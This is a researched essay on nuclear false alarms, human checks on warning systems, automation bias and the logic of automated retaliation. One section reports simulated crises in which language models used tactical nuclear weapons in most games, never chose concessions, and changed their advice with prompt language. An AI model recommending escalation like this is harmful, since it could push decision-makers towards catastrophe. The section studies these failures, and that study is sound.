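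NORAD constantly sent its command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip changed some of the zeros to twos after NORAD's main computer had analysed the sensor data, so NORAD's own screen never showed an attack.

Hart and Goldwater asked Air Force personnel why they had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The personnel said that the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

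Even so, it took 32 minutes to close the incident. NORAD had assessed the information as false before the Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, according to NORAD's timeline in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*. Hart and Goldwater say the officer convened it to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But that kind of conference set off protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

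Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred. Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The command's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews on any indication of an attack, however doubtful, because bombers have only minutes to escape. At this step, people acted much like a machine with a very low threshold, even though they knew about the fault. The command later changed the instruction so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

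Brown was more worried in private than he advised officials to sound in public. He told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) recommended answering outside questions by saying that human safeguards would "catch all false-alerts". He also saw a danger that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

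Robert Gates, a former member of the White House national security staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no missiles.

Gates's mention of exercise tapes suggests the call came in November 1979, and Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) gives that date, but Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because the first false reading that day came at 2:26 a.m., and the displays showed 2,020 intercontinental and 200 submarine-launched missiles, roughly the total Gates gives. On either date, Brzezinski was in a much worse position to judge than the duty officers, because he had only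 a number from a phone call and they could see that the sensors were blank.

### Petrov and the new satellites

The Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, formally entered service in December 1982, and by the following September it had seven working satellites. On the night of 26 September 1983, its software reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. These reports triggered a "missile attack" signal, which went automatically to the headquarters of the early-warning army and apparently to the General Staff.

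Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the satellite command centre. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the picture from the satellite's sensor did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false. No published log shows how long this took. An official commission later concluded that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting conditions.

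By Petrov's own account, the picture was only part of the reason. A surprise attack seemed unlikely despite the tension, the system was new and known to make mistakes, and the United States would not begin a nuclear war with so few missiles. (The usual figure is five.)

The number of missiles can be very strong evidence of whether an alarm is real. The invented sensor in the earlier example is 9,900 times as likely to sound an alarm during an attack as without one. If the prior probability of an attack is one in 10,000, an alarm has about a 50 percent chance of being real. Suppose that one in 1,000 real attacks would first appear as five missiles, but that one in ten false alarms would. The likelihood ratio for an alarm showing five missiles is then 99 instead of 9,900, and the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 1 percent. A program that treated any count above one as an attack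 would have missed this.

The political situation was less clear. Petrov thought it made an attack unlikely, but the KGB was running its VRYAN programme because Soviet leaders feared a surprise strike. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) quotes the 1990 intelligence review's conclusion that the United States may inadvertently have placed relations on "a hair trigger". The same political facts could have made an officer who shared the KGB's fears more inclined to believe the alarm.

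### How close was 1983?

Podvig considers the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerated. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and officers there knew the system was unreliable, so they would probably have recognised this one as false without Petrov's report. There is no evidence that they were considering acting on it. Even if they had been, the most serious step open to the leaders would have been to issue the preliminary command and then wait for nuclear explosions.

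The lack of evidence that the General Staff took the alarm seriously only weakly supports this argument, because few Soviet documents are public and there is hardly any evidence about the General Staff that night. The military also set up a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister, which suggests this alarm was more serious than most. And a preliminary command would have removed one of the barriers to a launch at a very tense time.

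Podvig still has the better case, because the procedure did not depend on anyone at the General Staff being calm or well informed. A false alarm produces no explosions, so leaders who followed the procedure would have had no reason to launch, whatever Petrov reported.

The 1983 false alarm is therefore better evidence about automation than about one officer's courage. The software produced a "missile attack" signal, and the equipment checks found no fault. A machine that launched on that signal would have started a nuclear war, while one with the same software and a rule to wait for explosions would not have.

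### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Russian warning equipment correctly detected a launch. The object was a Black Brant XII research rocket, launched from the Andøya range in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole, reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres, and passed through the field of view of a warning radar on the Kola peninsula. By all indications, the system generated an alarm.

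Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, and perhaps not their command centre either. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had launched from the site before. On that account, people lacked a fact that would have settled the question because others had failed to pass it on. Norway later changed its notification procedures.

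Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. Information about the launch seems to have reached a command centre in Moscow. The next day President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his nuclear briefcase to talk to military leaders during the incident. Podvig doubts this. No informed, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the briefcases that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated Yeltsin's to him the day after. Even if Yeltsin's claim is true, the standard procedure would have allowed him only to issue the preliminary command, and there is no account of him doing so.

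It is also unclear who decided that the rocket was harmless, when, or why. The incident is therefore poor evidence for human judgement, although people often cite it alongside Petrov's.

### Could a machine have used the same clues?

Some of what people relied on in the first three cases would be easy to include in a written rule.

| Reason for rejecting the alarm | When | Could a rule have used it? |
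|---|---|---|
| Direct sensor data showed no attack | 1979, 1980 | Yes, if the machine received the data |
| Command posts saw different numbers | 1980 | Yes, if the machine could compare them |
| The satellite picture showed no launch | 1983 | Yes, with software that could interpret it |
| Too few missiles for a first strike | 1983 | Yes, but an enemy could exploit it |
| The system was new and unreliable | 1983 | Only if someone had lowered its rating |
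| A surprise attack seemed unlikely | 1983 | Only through a prior that someone supplied |

The easy cases look easier now than they would have at the time. Strategic Air Command did not require warnings to be compared with the direct data until after the 1980 alarms. The officers on duty had compared them anyway, and they also noticed the odd pattern of numbers. Unlike a system that follows fixed rules, people can use a clue that nobody listed in advance.

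Lin uses the 1979 alarm to argue that an AI system limited to sensor data could not tell a realistic exercise from an attack, and would give leaders false confidence. But Brown's account shows that sensor data were enough for the officers to recognize the false alarm that day, because the real data were still arriving by another route and showed no attack.

Lin's argument works better when the false data enter at the sensor. On 13 January 1978, Podvig writes, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to demonstrate the equipment to a visiting Communist Party official. The commander had not told headquarters, and the radar reported a missile attack from China to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army called off the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. If a machine at the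 General Staff had relied on that radar, nothing in its data would have shown that this was a demonstration.

Lin's argument depends more on which information a system receives than on how intelligent it is. A capable AI system with access to maintenance logs, exercise schedules, launch notices and the news could also consider more than the sensor data. But each extra source could be wrong, late or forged. In 1995, the launch notice existed but did not reach the people who needed it.

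### How often people judge warnings

These famous alarms are a tiny share of the warnings officers assess. Hart and Goldwater's figures cover January 1979 through June 1980.

| | 1979 | January–June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 | 4 |
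| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There were about seven display conferences a day, and a possible threat to North America roughly twice a week. The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also reacted to other sources of heat. Officers called some of the routine conferences because staff were repositioning a sensor.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences followed detections of real objects rather than computer faults. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. Someone from the Pentagon called Odom at four in the morning, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in an exercise near the Kuril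 Islands. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible flight paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The officers ended that conference after five minutes.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. This is probably a mistake, because Odom noted in a White House memo that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that officers had contained the alarm below the level of such a conference.

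More importantly, the count leaves out cases before June 1980 in which a computer or communication line sent false information. NORAD did not record them, though its spokesmen thought they happened two or three times a year. These failures would matter most to an automatic system, and nobody knows how many there were in those years or how people dealt with them.

After the 1979 alarm, NORAD acquired a separate $16 million test centre to keep simulated attacks off the live system. GAO expected the fixes to prevent the same faults from recurring, but warned that no system could cover every exception. In 1985, GAO testified that false events "have not stopped".

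### Why the record flatters human judgement

There has never been a real nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false, and an officer who rejected them all without looking would have been right every time. The American memos do show officers checking the evidence, which is reassuring, but their success in rejecting false alarms is almost no evidence that they would recognise a real attack in time. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data.

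The number of serious cases is also small. Marsh counted six false alarms that led to threat assessment conferences, and officers rejected all six. If officers wrongly confirmed 39 percent of such alarms, they would still have about a 5 percent chance of rejecting six in a row. The true error rate is surely much lower, but six cases are too few to estimate how much lower.

The historical record is also subject to a selection effect. If officers had wrongly confirmed one of these alarms and a president had launched, the records might not have survived. Secrecy keeps less serious mistakes out of the record. Most of the machines' successes are missing too, because nobody writes a memo when software correctly discards a bad signal.

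Luck also helped. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if the Soviets had been testing missiles at the same time, or if political tension had been higher. The figures for ordinary warnings, 147 possible threats in 547 days, give a rough idea of the risk of an overlapping test. If possible threats and false alarms were unrelated, the chance that a possible threat would begin during a 32-minute false alarm was about 0.6 percent. The chance would be higher in a crisis, with more missiles and aircraft on the move.

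People also cause false alarms. The 1979 simulation reached the live screens because staff had connected a test computer to the warning system. In the 1978 false alarm, the Soviet radar commander was showing off to a visitor. In March 1979, Soviet equipment processed the path of an American missile, meant only for calibration, as a real attack. A year later, while American staff were testing a new radar not yet in service, the system matched a simulated target to a real one, and NORAD convened a display conference a minute later, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980).

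The best-known recent example was a public alert in January 2018, when a state employee in Hawaii sent out a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. No nuclear force depended on the message, so it is weak evidence about launch decisions, but it shows how differently people can respond to the same "yes". Many residents feared for their lives, while an observer quoted in Unredacted's *Federal Response to Hawaii Missile False Alert* saw most people in town still getting their coffee and doughnuts. Their disbelief could have killed them if the missile had been real.

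In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatically generated order to go on combat alert. According to Podvig, officers at all but one of the centres recognised the order as a mistake. The remaining centre commanded a division, and its officers put the division's missiles on alert. If the order had been to launch, that one division's obedience could have started a war.

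## When a human check is more than a formality

People in the Soviet division's chain of command carried out the mistaken order that put it on alert. Having a human in the loop guarantees only that the action cannot happen without a human act. The protection this gives depends on what the person is there to decide.

### Three different jobs

People in a nuclear chain of command do three jobs. Warning officers judge whether a report of an attack is true. The national leader judges whether launching in response would be wise. The staff and crews who receive a launch order authenticate it by checking that it came from someone entitled to give it.

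| Job | Who does it in the United States | What a "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the warning | Warning officers | There is no attack |
| Judging the response | The president | Launching would be wrong, even if the attack is real |
| Authenticating the order | War room staff and missile crews | The order is not genuine |

Authenticating a launch order and deciding whether to launch catch different errors. If a president believes a false alarm and orders a launch, the order is genuine, and a crew that authenticates it correctly will fire. More authenticators would make it harder for an impostor or a rogue officer to start a war, but they would not stop a president who is mistaken.

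A person can be necessary to a launch and still exercise little judgement, as American missile crews show. A launch depends on spoken orders from the president that pass down a hierarchy of officers, according to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. At the bottom, two officers in an underground launch centre compare a coded message with codes from a locked safe. If the codes match, they turn their keys together. They don't see the satellite or radar data, and the message doesn't include the reasons for the order.

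In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training in California to be a missile launch officer. He asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, and a board of inquiry recommended his discharge. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know whether the order was justified. Hering replied that he did, because he was a human being, and the dispute ended his military career.

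The Air Force had a serious argument against letting crews judge launch orders. A crew underground knows less about the attack than almost anyone above it, so its opinion of the order would be worth little. If crews weighed each order, a president could not count on retaliation, and an enemy might strike first in the hope that enough crews would refuse for it to survive. But Hering had found a real gap. The president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, so if the crews may not ask whether the order is sane, nobody in the chain of command has the job of asking.

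Even the president's judgement can become a formality. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the warning system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". A president with six minutes and no separate source of information can still decide whether to retaliate, but has to trust the system's report that an attack is under way.

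### What people do with a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. In nuclear warning, automation bias could lead people to launch in response to a false alarm, while algorithm aversion could lead them to dismiss a correct warning of an attack.

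*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its partly hidden wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told either that the adviser had been extensively tested or that it was still being tested. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

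Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, rose to 25 percent for those who knew a little more, and fell to 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI understand what it can do but not where it fails.

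Changing an answer can be the right choice, though, when the first answer was wrong and the advice is good. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. For people who were that unsure, taking a second opinion was often sensible. The study is therefore better evidence about who relies on advice than about who relies on it too much.

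*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that measured errors directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. The paper compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. It measures automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see that the advice was wrong. It estimates that members of the public followed wrong AI advice 18.2 percent of the time and cadets 8.3 percent. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

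That is encouraging, because a good checker should trust a tested system more than an untested one. It is less clear why the two groups differed. The cadets were better at the task from the start, answering 77 percent of practice questions correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public. They also took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they do not claim to have proved that military training caused it.

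Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion much more common than automation bias. Relying on this figure would be a mistake.

The researchers say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But they report 1,592 trials, and 702 people doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, would produce about 1,560 trials with AI advice in total. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person. If so, many of the "rejections" were people keeping a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed.

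Experts also defer to wrong advice from AI. *Stuck on Suggestions*, a pathology experiment from 2026, asked medical experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. The important question was whether the percentage exceeded 25. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts moved their estimates across that threshold to agree with the AI. In doing so, they corrected 29 errors of their own and abandoned 38 correct judgements. Under time pressure, they did not follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

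Checking also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. Reliable machines can also make people less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

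Most of this research was done in conditions quite unlike those in a warning centre. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews 22 studies of reliance on AI, of which 20 used lay people or paid online workers and about a third only simulated the AI. The West Point experiment also could not test whether people notice a problem that the machine does not flag, such as an attack that a warning system has missed.

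### The Patriot shootdowns

The same problem appeared in a military system in 2003, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that human operators were in the loop.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed their own battery was the target. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, they had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the airspace. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The summary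 concludes that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot system misidentified an American Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its missiles hit the aircraft and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to machine failures, human failures and an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

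The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado faced a small version of the launch-on-warning decision. They had a machine's report that a weapon was coming towards them, a deadline, and the fear that if they waited they would be unable to respond. They were free to hold fire, but had little besides the machine's report to base a refusal on.

Giving people the final decision does not guarantee restraint, because they can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

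### What a real check needs

A human check is useful only if the person's answer would differ between a real attack and a false alarm. Suppose that half of a machine's alarms in a crisis are real. If an officer confirms 95 percent of the real ones and only 5 percent of the false ones, a confirmed alarm has a 95 percent chance of being real. If the officer instead confirms 99 percent of the real ones and 98 percent of the false ones, the chance is still about 50 percent, so the check adds almost nothing.

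For a human check to be more than a formality, the officer needs information that did not come through the machine. In 1979 and 1980, officers could dismiss false attack warnings because they had direct feeds from the sensors. Software that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data into one score may leave the officer no separate source to check it against. A designer could prevent this by keeping at least one source out of the score and sending it straight to the officer, though the score would then be slightly less accurate.

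An adversary might also corrupt the officer's other sources. Avin and Amadae describe how a state could use machine learning to profile the people in another country's nuclear forces and send each of them tailored messages, news stories or forged videos. One possible aim would be to make a nuclear response to an ambiguous situation less likely. They concede that a path from an attack on a peripheral system to an unauthorised launch is difficult to trace. Still, an officer who checks the news to judge whether an attack is plausible is relying on a source much easier to manipulate than a military radar.

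Access to raw data matters because a summary can leave out the clue that would expose an error. Participants in the aircraft experiments could look at the picture themselves, but an officer whose screen shows only "attack, 98 percent" cannot check the data behind it. A machine-learning system may also have no written rule that the officer can question. Even when raw data are available, officers who rarely use them may lose the skill to read them.

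Time is the condition that AI seems most likely to improve. In a January 2025 debate reported by Breaking Defense, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that faster analysis of a missile's type and flight path would leave more of its half-hour flight for human judgement. Messmer also thinks that AI in early warning could give leaders longer to decide. Those extra minutes would be valuable, but commanders may use them for something other than checking. Kahn and colleagues describe how the United States reportedly used its Maven targeting software in the war against Iran to do in minutes work that had taken hours or days, which sped up a campaign against thousands of targets. In nuclear warning, the saved time would help the person checking only if the procedure reserved it for checking.

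The person also needs the authority to say no, and a refusal has to stop the next step. If software sends an alarm to the leaders automatically, as Podvig thinks the Soviet system may have done with the largest alarms, they will have seen the word "attack" before they hear an officer's objection. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation can order its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. If this led to a mistake, the people who wrote the procedure would be at fault, even if the mistake looked like an operator's bias.

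Finally, a justified refusal must not ruin the person who makes it. Messmer writes that Petrov's superiors officially reprimanded him for not following protocol, although his judgement was correct. Machine learning could make refusal riskier still. If an officer overrules a system that reported 98 percent confidence, the log will record that number, but the officer may have no raw data to cite in defence. Following the system is then safer for the officer's career, even if the officer believes it is wrong.

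Years of good performance can weaken a check even when all these conditions are formally met. Falcone and colleagues point out that a warning system will usually be correct simply because there is usually no attack. The sensor in the earlier example would be right in 99.99 percent of ten-minute periods, and a program that always answered "no attack" would be right even more often, but it would miss a real attack. In the same debate as Mineiro, Paul Scharre warned that a system could perform well enough in peacetime that people stopped questioning it, then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

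Some advocates of AI would still leave the final decision to a human. Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on nuclear arms control, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI "has to be throughout" the nuclear command system because it will greatly help early warning, but that "pressing the button must stay with the president". This rule does not by itself give the president any way to tell whether the warning is true.

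### Language models as advisers

A language model with no power to launch could still influence a nuclear decision by summarising the evidence or recommending a response. Researchers have begun to test what such models recommend in simulated crises, and the results vary greatly with the test's design.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, were used in 95 percent of the games, and strategic nuclear strikes were threatened in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

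A player reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, the game replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more violent one, as it occasionally did to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. The opponent could see the action but not that it was accidental, which is the closest the game came to a false alarm.

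GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. This is worrying for any adviser on launch on warning, where the deadline is central. But Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed from the open-ended ones in other ways. In addition, a losing player in the game would be defeated for good at the deadline, whereas a president who lets a warning deadline pass may still be able to retaliate from submarines.

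A much larger test produced far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios with five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, although some threatened it in more than 20 percent. The researchers asked each question five times. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the questions, and on 24 percent the same model switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options.

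In an adviser, that inconsistency may matter more than the average. A leader might ask once during an alarm and never learn that the model would have answered differently a minute later. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because some of it could reflect the countries' real doctrines.

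Advice that changes with the language is harder to defend. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state whose opponent could not retaliate. In a scenario where the state was certain to win without a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate to 93 percent. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37 percent. Five of the other models recommended a strike in most runs regardless of language.

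| Study | Set-up | Options per move | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 21 full games, three models | 30 | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 76 single-question crises, eight models | 5 | Under 2% of each model's answers |
| Touchent | One final move, nine models | 11 | 0% to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |

Part of the gap between the first two results arises because each game contains many choices. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices across both players. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it at least once. The rest must come from the models and the design. Payne's players faced an opponent who was also escalating, and in some scenarios Payne told them that their opportunity might not come again. Touchent went further, making launch the winning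 move every time and telling the model that its leaders expected it to win.

A fixed menu of options lets a researcher change the language, the country or the wording and see whether the advice changes. A model that gives different advice on the same facts is unreliable, even if the game is artificial. Payne's menu also supports a narrower conclusion about concessions, because the models had eight available and never chose one.

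But none of these percentages estimates how often a model would recommend a launch in a real alarm. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their menu had no option to request more information, which may be the best available answer in a nuclear alarm. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics tested, the alternatives the models proposed were mostly combinations of the listed options or conditional versions of them. The study also had no human participants, so it cannot show whether experts would have been more cautious or more consistent.

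The games also test models on only one of the three human jobs, choosing a wise response to a crisis. The prompt describes the crisis as fact, but an adviser during an alarm would first have to help establish whether the attack was real.

### An AI that argues the alarm is false

Sankaran proposes giving that job to a deliberately one-sided AI. When the warning system reported an attack, this separate program would look for evidence that none was happening and present the case for restraint. Developers would train it on past false alarms and failures, and it would examine the alert from several perspectives besides the technical one. Nobody has publicly tested such a system.

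The idea addresses a real weakness, because people under pressure may look for reasons to agree with the machine. A second machine could give them the opposing case within seconds. It could check whether a research rocket was due to launch, whether technicians were running a test, or whether a radar that should have detected the missiles had failed to do so. Sankaran's human models are Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general who recommended against raising readiness during a NATO exercise in 1983 while Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. The US intelligence review of 1990 called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". A program that found specific reasons for doubt would be a better safeguard than luck or instinct.

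The program's arguments would help only if they were less convincing in a real attack. Suppose again that half of the alarms are real, and that the program finds a convincing innocent explanation for 90 percent of false alarms and 10 percent of real attacks. Finding an explanation then lowers the chance of an attack from 50 to 10 percent, and failing to find one raises it to 90 percent. If the program can produce a convincing explanation for every alarm, real or false, the chance stays at 50 percent and the leader learns nothing. This is a serious risk because language models are good at writing persuasive arguments.

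Developers would again have no real attacks to train it on. An adversary who knew the training cases could also try to make a real strike resemble one of them. Because every alarm so far has been false, the program would build up a perfect record by always recommending restraint. People could then come to trust its "no" as blindly as they might trust another machine's "yes".

Some evidence suggests that machine advice can improve human judgement. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the participants who had done worst in practice were more likely to change a wrong answer when an AI suggested a correction. Their accuracy ranged from around 50 percent among those with the least background in AI to nearly 70 percent among those with the most. The pathologists corrected 29 of their errors with an AI's help, and volunteers in the earlier alarm experiments did better when the machine graded its warnings.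 In the aircraft task, people could compare the advice with the picture in front of them. Sankaran's program would similarly need to point to evidence an officer could check, such as a blank radar screen or a scheduled rocket launch that a phone call could confirm.

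## Why a fixed "yes" might deter, and what it costs

A person who can reject a false alarm can also decline to retaliate after a real attack. A country that fears starting a war by mistake wants that person in place. But an attacker might hope that the person won't retaliate, so some strategists have argued that a state would be safer if nobody could block retaliation.

### Why an attacker might doubt the threat

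Suppose an enemy has destroyed a country's missile fields and several of its cities, but some of its submarines survive. The country had threatened retaliation to prevent this attack, and the threat failed. Firing now would kill millions of people and probably bring further strikes on the cities still standing. The leader might fire anyway, out of anger or duty, or to destroy weapons the enemy has not yet used. But a leader who thinks only about what happens next may see nothing to gain. An enemy who foresees this has less reason to fear the threat. This is the commitment problem: others may not believe a threat that its maker would have no reason to carry out.

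The economist Thomas Schelling, who put commitment at the centre of deterrence theory in 1960, argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, and an enemy who sees the fire knows the army will fight. The usual illustration for nuclear deterrence is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can still swerve to avoid a crash.

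Even without automation, leaders can give up some control over the decision to launch. They can put missiles on high alert, let junior officers launch them, or stake their reputation on a public threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out in *Delegating Destruction* that in all these cases a person must still choose to launch, unless something malfunctions. A computer would not consider whether a nuclear war was worth fighting unless its programmers had designed it to.

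How certain retaliation has to be depends on what the attacker stands to win and lose. Let *r* be the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation, *G* the gain from an attack that goes unanswered, and *L* the loss from one that does not. Attacking is a bad bet when

*r* × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *G*

or, rearranged, when *r* > *G* / (*G* + *L*). If the loss would be 99 times as large as the gain, a 1 percent chance of retaliation is enough to deter. If it would be nine times as large, 10 percent is enough. In either case, a machine that raised *r* from 90 to 100 percent would add nothing, because the attacker was already deterred.

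This suggests that the commitment problem is small for a massive nuclear attack, where *L* is enormous, and larger for threats over smaller stakes. But the formula assumes that the attacker expects peace if it doesn't attack. Leaders who believe the other side is about to strike expect war either way, and if they think they will suffer less by going first, even certain retaliation may not stop them.

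An attacker can also doubt whether anyone will be *able* to retaliate, and a decapitation strike exploits that doubt. Automation is supposed to remove doubts about both ability and willingness. Hidden submarines and spare command posts address only the doubt about ability, and people who argue about automated retaliation often answer one doubt with evidence about the other.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

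In 1960 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the research organisation RAND, imagined the most extreme form of the irrevocable threat. An extract from his book *On Thermonuclear War*, reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), describes a device that would cost perhaps $10 billion and whose only function is to destroy all human life. It sits thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets it off.

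Apart from coding errors, which Kahn called an important technical consideration, this looks like the ideal deterrent to a direct attack. The attacker would die along with everyone else, and no American would have to choose revenge.

Kahn then imagined using the doomsday machine to deter lesser offences. The United States would publish a list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected one. The Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own list, and each list would probably begin by forbidding the other side to have a doomsday machine. Neither side could then back down, as in a game of chicken where both drivers have thrown out their steering wheels.

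Kahn wrote that the machine would maximise the chance that deterrence worked, but he rejected it as "totally unsatisfactory" because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He thought most decision-makers would rather surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one. Automated retaliation with ordinary nuclear weapons is closer to another device he imagined, the "Homicide Pact Machine", which would automatically destroy both countries, but not the whole world, if deterrence failed. Kahn saw many of the same drawbacks in it, in a less extreme form, and considered it dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre.

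According to a Hudson Institute summary of the book, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident prone and controllable. A fully inexorable weapon probably could not also be fully controllable. Officers who run nuclear forces know a milder version of this conflict as the "always-never dilemma". Their weapons must always be ready to launch but must never launch by accident or without authority. Horowitz and colleagues cite Scott Sagan's judgement that meeting both demands is effectively impossible.

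### Is it rational to bind oneself?

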